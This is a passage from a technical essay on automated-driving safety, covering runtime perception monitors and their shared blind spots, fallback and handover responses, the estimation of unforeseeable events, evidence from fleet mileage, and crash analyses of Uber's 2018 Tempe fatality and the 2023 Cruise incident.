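| Approaching the end of the ODD | Position on the map, weather and light measurements | Hand over or stop before the limit | The weather changes faster than the car can respond |
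| Inattentive Level 2 driver | Camera on the face, force on the steering wheel | Warn, slow down and stop | The driver deceives the sensor |

The dead traffic light shows that a missing signal can be informative. Jha and colleagues point out that detailed maps give the software the locations of traffic lights in advance. A car with such a map can therefore treat the absence of any lit signal as a problem to resolve, whereas a car without one may not detect the light at all. Maps go out of date, though, and are often unreliable at roadworks.

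Hazard analysis should include driver misuse that developers can reasonably expect. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes a Peugeot 508 that left a motorway with its driver assistance switched on. The driver was sitting in the back, boasting that a water bottle was driving the car. The bottle imitated the force of a hand on the steering wheel.

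The steering sensor worked correctly, but it measured force when the developers needed to know whether someone was watching the road. A camera aimed at the driver's face measures attention more directly, and a seat sensor would make the trick with the bottle harder. Drivers will look for ways round these too, so developers have to watch for new tricks after release and update the procedure.

### Detecting a problem while driving

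The simplest monitors are plausibility checks, which compare a result with something it should agree with. A pedestrian should not jump 10 m between two images, a result should carry a recent time stamp, and radar and camera should place the same vehicle at about the same distance. Such checks need little computing power, and engineers can explain why each alarm occurred. However, they catch only contradictions, so they raise no alarm if the camera and the radar both miss a person.

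According to Molloy and McDermid, cameras now rarely fail completely, but software has difficulty detecting intermittent faults and faults in the analogue part of the sensor while the car is driving. The planner also has no other picture of the road to compare with the one it receives.

A second approach is to estimate how uncertain the network is. Most detectors give a confidence score with each object, such as 0.93 for a pedestrian. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 93 per cent of detections scored 0.93 are correct. Molloy and McDermid warn that networks are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training, where a warning would help most.

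Developers can instead run several separately trained networks and measure how much their answers differ. Five networks need about five times as much computing, and if they were all trained on the same incomplete data, they can all give the same wrong answer. Uncertainty scores for detected objects also don't cover a pedestrian the network misses, because that pedestrian has no box in the output to score.

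Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an image resembles the training data. One method records the network's internal values for the training images and measures how far the values for a new image lie from them. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. However, the network may still process an unfamiliar image correctly, for example by recognising a pedestrian in front of an unusually coloured building. It may also miss a pedestrian in an ordinary street, where the monitor would raise no alarm because the image resembles the training data.

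Other monitors learn from the driving network's mistakes. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to predict whether a driving model would fail within the next two seconds. They split about 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part and the failure predictor on the model's errors on the second, then tested on the third.

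Hecker and colleagues counted any large difference from the human driver's speed or steering as a failure. That makes labels easy to produce, but a car that slows down earlier than the human did would also count as failing.

A monitor can also track driving conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes this for an automated parking system. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its causes back to conditions the car can measure, including rain, fog, light and speed. A Bayesian network combines these measurements with evidence about the training data and the detector. While the car drives, the network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how certain that estimate is.

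They also let software learn the limits of the ODD from simulated drives, but engineers need to review such limits before using them. For example, in heavy rain at more than about 57 km/h, the learned rules place the car inside the ODD when visibility is at most 2,615 m and outside it when visibility is better. This is more likely to reflect a chance pattern in the simulations than a real benefit of fog.

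All these monitors need a threshold, and a stricter one catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Suppose perception fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with another road user, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the encounters without a failure. In a million encounters, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 failures and raise 9,990 false alarms. Because failures are so rare, only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

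### When the monitor fails with the network

In the same example, if the network fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures, 1 in 10,000 encounters remains dangerous. This tenfold improvement depends on the monitor catching 90 per cent of the failures that actually occur.

Suppose the monitor uses the same camera as the network and cannot notice half of the failures, such as those in which fog hides a pedestrian from both. It catches 90 per cent of the other half. If p is the network's failure rate, b the share of failures to which the monitor is blind and c the share it catches of the rest, the remaining rate is

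p × [b + (1 − b)(1 − c)]

With p = 1/1,000, b = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this gives 5.5 dangerous encounters in 10,000, so the monitor cuts the risk by less than half. The next table shows the effect of improving the monitor.

| Share of failures the monitor cannot notice | Remaining per 10,000 if it catches 90% of the rest | Remaining per 10,000 if it catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
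| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.05 |

Raising the catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent removes nine tenths of the remaining risk if there is no shared blind spot, but only about 8 per cent if a shared blind spot covers half of the failures. In the second case, the money would be better spent on a different kind of sensor.

A test can easily hide a monitor's blind spot. If engineers cover the lens or add noise to the images, they create failures that the monitor was designed to notice, and it may catch 90 per cent of these but only 45 per cent of real failures. Measuring the detection rate on real failures is slow, because at 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, the team needs about 100,000 encounters to collect 100 failures.

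The design partly indicates where the blind spots might be. For example, Hecker and colleagues' failure predictor uses the same type of network and the same camera images as the driving model. It can learn to flag complicated junctions as difficult, but neither network can detect a person the camera does not capture. A shared power supply, clock or set of training images creates a similar dependence.

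In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) propose a separate supervisor that is simpler than the main driving system and built differently. One part checks the main system for critical errors, and another can drive the car to a safe stop. They recommend predictable algorithms based on physical models, since engineers can analyse these more fully than a large network. They also warn that using different designs does not by itself guarantee safety, and note that aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on several versions of a program because the benefit is hard to quantify.

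The supervisor can also fail. In Törngren and colleagues' design, the car must then reach a minimal risk condition even if the main system still works, because nothing could take over after a second fault.

### Deciding what to do and driving more cautiously

After an alarm, the car needs a response that fits the problem and the traffic. Writing a separate rule for every combination soon becomes impractical. In *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, Gleirscher (2017) combined ten causal factors for a Level 4 car, including a sensor fault, bad weather, an inattentive driver and a shortage of electric power. He obtained 7,128 possible states and 51,984 transitions between them when he allowed for the stages each factor can pass through. Considering only the ways a risk directly arises reduced this to 112 states and 372 transitions.

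Engineers can simplify further by grouping problems by the abilities the car has left. Whether mud, glare or a broken cable disables the front camera, the car loses the same view of the road and may need the same first response. The cause matters later because glare often passes within seconds, while a broken cable needs repair.

The mildest response is to continue with tighter limits. Törngren and colleagues treat direct sunlight on the cameras as a reason to drive more conservatively for a short period. The car must be slow enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect obstacles. With braking of 7 m/s² and a delay of one second, a car that can detect obstacles at 80 m can drive at up to 98 km/h. If rain halves the range to 40 m, the limit falls to 64 km/h. This works only if the car has an accurate estimate of its current range, and an empty road offers few objects for checking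 that estimate.

Another response is to correct individual commands. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analyse a planned flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft in formation with another. An independent monitor checks each command before it reaches the aircraft. If the command is safe, the monitor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the safe command closest to the one the network wanted, which means choosing the command u that minimises

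‖u_wanted − u‖²

while keeping within every safety limit. In a car, the network might ask for an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the distance to the lorry ahead requires braking of at least 0.5 m/s². The monitor would command exactly 0.5 m/s² of braking.

The safety limits have to account for future states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. A monitor that checked only distance would react too late, so it also has to check speed.

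They distinguish this kind of filter from a monitor that switches to a prepared manoeuvre, such as a turn away from the other aircraft. Some monitors return control to the network as soon as the danger has passed, while others keep it until the system meets set conditions. Returning control quickly suits a brief error, but if the fault comes and goes, the car could alternate between braking and accelerating. All these monitors, like the rule-based speed limit described earlier, depend on information about where the other vehicles are.

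### Handing over and stopping

At Level 3, the car can ask the user to take over, but the user may be reading and needs time to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. If the car allows ten seconds for this at 108 km/h, it travels 300 m before the user has control, about twice the target detection range for driverless racing cars.

So a handover works best for events the car knows about well in advance, such as the end of a mapped motorway. Roadworks it first sees 150 m ahead are too close for a handover, and the car must be able to slow down or stop without help. The two-second warning from Hecker and colleagues' predictor corresponds to only 60 m at this speed. It might help a driver who is watching the road, or let the car brake earlier, but it would be of little use to a driver who is reading.

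Molloy and McDermid go further and argue that it is neither reasonable nor ethical to expect a person to supervise an automated lane-keeping system of this kind. A driver cannot easily tell when a network's performance has declined, and a software update can change the car's behaviour overnight. Their argument is weaker against a planned handover with plenty of notice, provided the car can stop safely if the driver does not respond.

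Törngren and colleagues mention the left lane of a motorway and a tunnel as places where simply stopping could be dangerous. Suppose a car has stopped in a live lane just beyond a bend, and a driver approaching at 130 km/h first sees it from 100 m away. If that driver reacts after one second, brakes at 7 m/s² and cannot change lanes, they will hit the stopped car at about 73 km/h.

Braking hard can cause a collision even before the car has stopped. Molloy and McDermid give the example of an emergency braking system reacting to a nonexistent obstacle and causing a rear-end crash. At 108 km/h, a following driver who brakes equally hard but one second later needs a gap of at least 30 m, and many drivers keep less.

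This changes the value of the monitor with 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Suppose the car brakes hard after every alarm, and one in ten of the failures the monitor catches would otherwise have led to a collision. The monitor then prevents 90 collisions. If one in 1,000 false alarms causes a rear-end collision, the monitor also causes about 10 collisions and is still worthwhile. If one in 100 does, it causes about 100 and makes the car more dangerous overall.

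The car can reduce this conflict by responding in stages. It might release the accelerator as soon as one sensor reports a possible obstacle and brake hard only when a second sensor confirms it or when waiting longer would make a stop impossible. The car can't always wait for confirmation because the second sensor may be the one that has failed.

Stopping in a better place, such as the hard shoulder, takes more equipment than stopping in the lane, because the car has to detect traffic beside and behind it, steer, and keep its computer running for perhaps half a minute. The fallback therefore needs enough sensors to find a gap, and its own power in case the main supply is what failed. The planner can also send the brake and steering computers a short emergency path with every normal one, which they can follow as a last resort if the planner stops responding. The emergency path is safe for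 only a few seconds, because traffic soon moves into the space that was free when the planner calculated it.

A response that is safe for one car may be unsafe when a whole fleet does it. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights across a district and every driverless taxi stops at the next junction, the stopped cars can block buses and ambulances. Developers therefore need a procedure for crossing or leaving a junction when its lights are out, or enough remote staff to help many cars at once.

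## Unforeseeable events

The last of the four classes of causes covers events that analysts could not reasonably have listed. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that developers cannot foresee every situation an automated vehicle will meet over its lifetime. For example, a car can have a procedure for power cuts only if its designers thought of them. The class is hard to apply because an event can also surprise a team for other reasons, such as bad luck or too little data.

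### Three kinds of uncertainty

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty by how they relate to the analyst's model of the car and its surroundings.

Aleatory uncertainty is randomness within the model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the examples of a pedestrian suddenly appearing in the lane and a brake system failing. Analysts know that both events are possible and can estimate how often they happen, but cannot predict when.

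Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that the analysts are aware of. For example, a team may know that its network misses some vehicles in heavy rain but have only 40 recordings from which to estimate how many. More recordings would reduce this uncertainty.

Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant, which is therefore absent from the model. Gansch and Adee illustrate it with an imaginary universe that seems to contain only two planets. Observers can model the planets by calculating their orbits from Newton's laws or by estimating their positions from many observations. If an unknown third planet disturbs the other two, both models are wrong, and the observers have to add the third planet to correct them because more precise figures for the two known planets will not help.

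*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) gives two examples of unforeseeable events. E-scooters were not part of road traffic a decade earlier, and Volvo's system for detecting large animals could not handle the way kangaroos move.

An event is ontologically uncertain if a team's model omits it, even through carelessness. It is unforeseeable only if a competent team could not reasonably have included it. If a team preparing a car for Australian roads omits kangaroos from its model, meeting one is ontologically uncertain but foreseeable. Kangaroos are common in Australia, so the team should have included them.

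The remedy depends on the kind of uncertainty. Redundant sensors and networks that estimate their own uncertainty can help a car tolerate known gaps. Gansch and Adee think these methods can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build only existing knowledge into the car. They recommend monitoring the fleet in use and updating it. They are a little too pessimistic about simple safeguards, since a car that brakes for any solid object in its path will also brake for objects its engineers didn't foresee.

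### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas. The examples in the table are invented.

| Area | Known? | Hazardous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops |
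| 2 | Yes | Yes | Low sun hides a pedestrian, and testers have recorded the car failing to brake |
| 3 | No | Yes | Two people carry a large mirror across the road, and the car would treat the reflection as free space |
| 4 | No | No | Someone leads a llama across the road, and the car would stop, although nobody has tested this |

Development should reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3 to an acceptable level. Analysis, simulation and road tests move scenarios from area 3 to area 2 by revealing them. Engineers then either change the design, moving the scenarios to area 1, or narrow the ODD to exclude them. A longer list of known hazards can therefore be a sign of progress, provided the team then deals with them.

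Area 3 can also grow. A new kind of vehicle may appear on the road, or the company may start driving in another city. A retrained network may fail in an untested scenario that the old network happened to handle.

Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, describe the areas as conceptual abstractions that express a goal. Adee criticizes the standard for offering several ways to search for hazardous scenarios but no argument that the search is exhaustive.

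Adee tried to improve the search with data from a lidar system that detects vehicles. Experts first drew up a model of why the system misses vehicles, with causes including occlusion, reflections and weather. Adee then used statistical tests on labelled recordings to look for further causes, and added traffic density to the model as a result. Dense traffic is foreseeable, so area 3 also contains ordinary conditions that the experts overlooked.

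### Estimating the chance of something new

A team can estimate how often new types of event will occur without knowing what they are. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes it in words as the fraction of a sample's elements that appear exactly once. If f₁ types appear once among n observations, the probability that the next observation is of a new type is approximately

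f₁/n

Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 unusual events and engineers sort them into types. If 120 types appear only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 120/10,000, or 1.2 per cent.

This works because each event in the log can be treated as if it had arrived last. Its type would then have been new only if none of the other 9,999 events shared it. That is true of the 120 events whose type occurred once, which are 1.2 per cent of the log.

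The algebra gives the same result. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n independent events with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly the average probability that an event is of a new type after n − 1 earlier ones.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for n events, the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n. For 10,000 events, this gives a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.8 percentage points. The error in the example should be smaller, because the worst case arises when new types are much more common than 1.2 per cent.

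If the fleet logs 1,000 events a week, the team should expect about 12 in the next week to be of types missing from the log. If the car responds unsafely to one in fifty of these, there will be about one unsafe response every four weeks. The team can estimate the number of new events from the log, but has to estimate the rate of unsafe responses some other way.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the log has a single entry for "animal on the road", the first kangaroo does not count as a new type, but it does if the log lists each species separately. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates this with movement data from wearable sensors. The recordings fell into 14 types when sorted by activity, 44 when sorted by activity and sensor tilt, and 78 when sorted by activity, tilt and movement intensity.

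With an even finer division, types with fewer than five recordings made up about 95 per cent of the data. Pal and colleagues found a similar share in the records of 275 hospital admissions, but we can infer little about driving from either result. For a car, a sensible rule is to separate two types only if they might need different responses or cause different perception errors.

Good–Turing estimation assumes that events are independent, that their probabilities stay the same and that the log includes every event. Traffic violates all three assumptions. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists events that affect many cars together, such as clock changes, blizzards and Halloween costumes. If 50 cars record the same flooded street, a rare type of event looks common and no longer counts among the types seen once, so the estimate can be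 too low.

Changes in traffic cause a larger problem. A log from before e-scooters existed cannot show how often cars would later meet them, and a log from a Phoenix summer does not show the conditions a car will meet in a Boston winter. A log may also omit an event because the car failed to detect it.

Engineers can check the estimate against later events. If they expect 12 events of new types among the next 1,000 and find 40, the road has probably changed or the original log was not representative. They can also calculate a separate estimate for each city and season, although each will then be based on fewer events.

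### The heavy-tail argument

New types of event matter more if there are very many of them. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary test programmes in the slides *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In each, the car drives a billion miles and meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
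| Average distance between encounters with a particular type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types seen in a billion miles | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every type seen | Very long, since almost none remain | 1.01 million miles |

In the second programme, the engineers fix about a thousand problems, but the car is hardly any safer. The surprises have a heavy tail, meaning a large share of the risk comes from types that are each very rare. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make such a car acceptably safe.

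The two programmes would be easy to tell apart from their logs, each of which would contain about 1,000 surprises. In the first log, almost no type of surprise would appear only once. In the second, about 990 types would, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new type would be 99 per cent.

Real traffic probably produces a mixture of common and rare surprises. Suppose half of the surprises come from 100 fairly common types and half from 100,000 very rare ones. Fixing everything seen in the first billion miles would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million to about 2 million miles. Fixing everything seen in the second billion would raise it only to about 2.02 million, so rapid early progress does not show that progress will continue.

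Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail" on the slide about the real world. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for a heavy tail. It reports that a shifted power law, a formula that gives extreme values more weight than a bell curve does, describes the variation in both human and automated driving. However, the result does not show how many new types of event remain, because these are different from extreme versions of ordinary driving behaviour.

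The argument also assumes that each fix removes only one type. A better detector for solid objects could remove thousands of types, including some that nobody has seen. The heavy tail is therefore a stronger argument against fixing problems one by one than against general improvements.

### Miles as evidence of safety

Instead of counting types of surprise, a team could try to measure the crash rate directly, since all surprises, listed or not, contribute to it. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to prove their safety this way. Traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the US in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven.

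*Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes an estimate that a company would need 275 million miles (443 million km) without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles match the human fatality rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The mileage follows from the rule of three, and a single fatality would raise it to about 435 million miles.

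By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, a distance that once seemed out of reach, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

This does not complete Kalra and Paddock's test. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell and was struck by another car. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. Waymo's software has also changed many times since the company began counting.

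The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes in five urban areas than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road, or roughly 185 instead of 1,026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or about 3 instead of 58. Because 3 is such a small count, the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as 8, but this would still be far below 58.

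Waymo produced these figures itself. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out motorways, covers places with practically no snow and does not match the time of day. Waymo also raised the injury figures for human drivers to allow for crashes that drivers never report to the police.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of US insurers, supports the general result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, but in Austin the overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers.

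Some critics accept the numbers but dispute what they measure. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that average human traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a comparison with it may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Koopman adds that overall safety figures can give too little weight to rare situations and smaller incidents. The president of the IIHS considers current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion.

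Unforeseeable events are hard to observe in advance mainly because they are rare. If a dangerous type of event occurs once per billion miles, there is only about a 24 per cent chance that 271 million miles of driving have included it. But if automated cars drove the roughly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, they would meet it about 3,000 times.

Miles driven can also supplement other evidence, as a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* suggests. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90 per cent confident that their car's fatality rate is a tenth of the human rate, and otherwise assume it equals the human rate. Driving 100 million miles without a fatality should then raise their confidence to about 96 per cent. The contributor warns that such calculations usually assume, wrongly, that nothing changes, so even this result is optimistic.

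### After the first encounter

Some surprises will remain, so the company needs a way to respond to each one before it recurs many times. Koopman, Kane and Black suggest closely monitoring unusual events and near misses so that engineers can act before a similar event causes a loss.

A larger fleet leaves less time to fix a hazard before it recurs. Waymo added 50 million miles in three months, or nearly 4 million a week. If a hazard occurs once per 10 million miles and a fix takes five weeks, a fleet of that size would encounter it about twice more before the fix arrives. A fleet ten times larger would encounter it about 19 times. In severe cases, the company has to be able to ground the fleet.

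Events that affect many cars at once leave less time to respond. If the hazard is a costume sold for Halloween, most encounters may happen on one evening. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman on a power cut that disables all of a city's traffic lights. If 98 per cent of 1,000 cars handle it correctly, the other 20 are in trouble and probably all need help at the same time.

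Help for driverless cars usually comes from remote assistants. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman considers them essential for driverless taxis outside very limited conditions. The car first has to recognise that it needs help, which is difficult because neural networks are often overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs enough information, time and control to resolve the problem, and may still make a mistake. For example, an assistant who joins late may not know that the car passed a "road closed" sign 400 metres back.

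Retraining may not fix the problem either. Koopman cites a report that a US school district tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end training makes unwanted behavior harder to remove.

### Driving models with broad knowledge

Developers would not need to retrain for every surprise if the car could apply knowledge from outside driving. A vision-language model trained on pictures and text from many sources may have learned what a kangaroo is and that it jumps, even if no kangaroo appears in the driving data. In Koopman's example with 100,000 types of surprise, a model that safely handled half of those it had not encountered before would double the average distance between unsafe surprises from 1 million to 2 million miles. Individually fixing the surprises found over a billion miles of driving would raise it to only 1.01 million.

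Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. An automated car may drive on after stopping at the first sign, but at the second it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so the model has to identify how they are related as well as recognise each one.

Oh and Lee's results, described earlier, give reason for caution because much of one vision-language model's improvement at stopping came from stopping more often in general. A car that stops for everything unfamiliar would score well on a test of unexpected hazards but would block traffic and risk rear-end collisions.

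The driving data may also limit what such a model learns. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, argues that models improve slowly because a recording shows only one of several safe choices and each rare scenario appears only a few times. A model might therefore recognise a flooded junction from its general knowledge but have seen too few examples to learn how to drive through or around it. Mobileye has a commercial interest, so its argument needs independent testing.

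A fair test would use events that are missing from the model's driving data and include harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. The model should also control the car during the test, because *LaWanle* showed that good scores on short plans can be misleading. The number of different types of event matters more than the number of recordings. A model that handled 300 randomly chosen new types without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1 per cent on new types.

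### A real cause or an excuse

Critics can reasonably object that calling an event "unforeseeable" gives a company an easy excuse. Koopman complains that companies use the term "edge case", meaning a rare situation that needs special attention in the design, to deflect embarrassing news. The word "unforeseeable" also creates a bad incentive, because a team that searches less thoroughly will meet more events that it can describe this way. Many supposed surprises are ordinary situations. Koopman calls stopping at a dead traffic light "table stakes", meaning the least one should expect, and Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle roadworks.

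The objection can go further, because almost any event is foreseeable if described broadly enough, as the wearable rain shelter in the earlier table showed. For example, "an unfamiliar vehicle appears on the road" covers any new kind of vehicle.

The best argument for keeping the class is that engineers often cannot tell from a broad description what to build. They cannot infer from "unfamiliar vehicle" how fast an e-scooter accelerates or that its rider may switch between road and pavement. If every unlisted event counts as poor foresight, investigators will always find somebody who should have known, and the company may respond by lengthening the list. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety standards already concentrate on specifically identified hazards, although driverless cars operate in an open world. A class for unlisted events gives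 developers a reason to pay for monitoring, remote help and rapid updates.

Both sides can be right about different events. The table applies the definition used so far to several examples.

| Event | What analysts could have known | Class |
|---|---|---|
| An animal detector cannot cope with kangaroos in Australia | Kangaroos are common there, and testers could have recorded how they move | Inadequate off-line procedures |
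| A network misses people in yellow raincoats | Rain and yellow clothing are ordinary parts of traffic | Inadequate off-line procedures |
| A power cut disables traffic lights across a city | Power cuts happen regularly | Inadequate on-line procedures |
| Rental e-scooters appear after the car's release | Small vehicles existed, but not this pattern of use | Unforeseeable until the first reports |

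Only the e-scooters remain in the class, and whether they belong there depends on whether a broader description would have led to a different design. If designing for a "person moving at cycling speed on any small vehicle" would have been enough for the car to respond safely, the e-scooter was foreseeable for design purposes. By the same reasoning, the rain shelter probably belongs under inadequate design, because a broader description would already have justified a detector for any solid object.

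As with unrealistic goals, evidence about whether an event was foreseeable should date from before the event. Useful records include the team's hazard list, the guide words it applied, incident reports from other companies and the scenarios it considered but rejected. A company that cannot produce such records has little basis for calling an event unforeseeable.

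## Sorting the causes of real crashes

Crash investigators know which event they have to explain, and they often have the car's recordings. Two crashes of automated cars, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, left especially detailed public records. The investigators did not use the four classes of causes, so the tables below apply the earlier rule and sort their findings by when each cause entered the system and who could have removed it.

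### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

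| Seconds before impact | Speed | The system's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
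| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors first detected the woman from about 107 m away, which left plenty of room to stop, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

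At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and the software began what Uber called action suppression. This procedure applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software held off braking for one second while it rechecked the danger and the supervisor had a chance to take over. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h.

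Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms. When suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the woman. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 30 km/h, or to roughly 50 km/h with the limit on how fast braking could build up. Removing the one-second wait would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Uber later removed the wait and raised the limit to 20 m/s³. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

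The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and still prevent the crash.

| Finding | Class | How certain the class is |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks | Inadequate design: missing requirement | Clear: Uber trained its supervisors to expect such pedestrians |
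| It discarded earlier positions when the classification changed | Inadequate design: tracking method | Clear |
| It never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Inadequate off-line procedures or inadequate design | Open: the reason for the wrong classifications is unknown |
| It held back braking and would not brake hard to soften an impact | Inadequate on-line procedures: foreseeable event | Disputable: Uber chose this behaviour deliberately, so it could also count as design |
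| Uber switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking | Inadequate design: no independent check | Clear |
| The car did not warn the supervisor when she looked away | Inadequate on-line procedures: foreseeable event | Disputable: her conduct and the company's oversight also explain it |

Uber and Volvo switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course and found that it either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar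 frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking commands would take priority, so the developers could have removed this cause earlier.

None of the findings is a system fault, since the driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip. The findings aren't unforeseeable events either, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the supervisors told investigators they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

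### The pedestrian dragged in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped and then dragged her along the road. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their reports into one timeline. The table gives the timeline's main points.

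| Seconds from impact | Speed of the robotaxi | Event |
|---|---|---|
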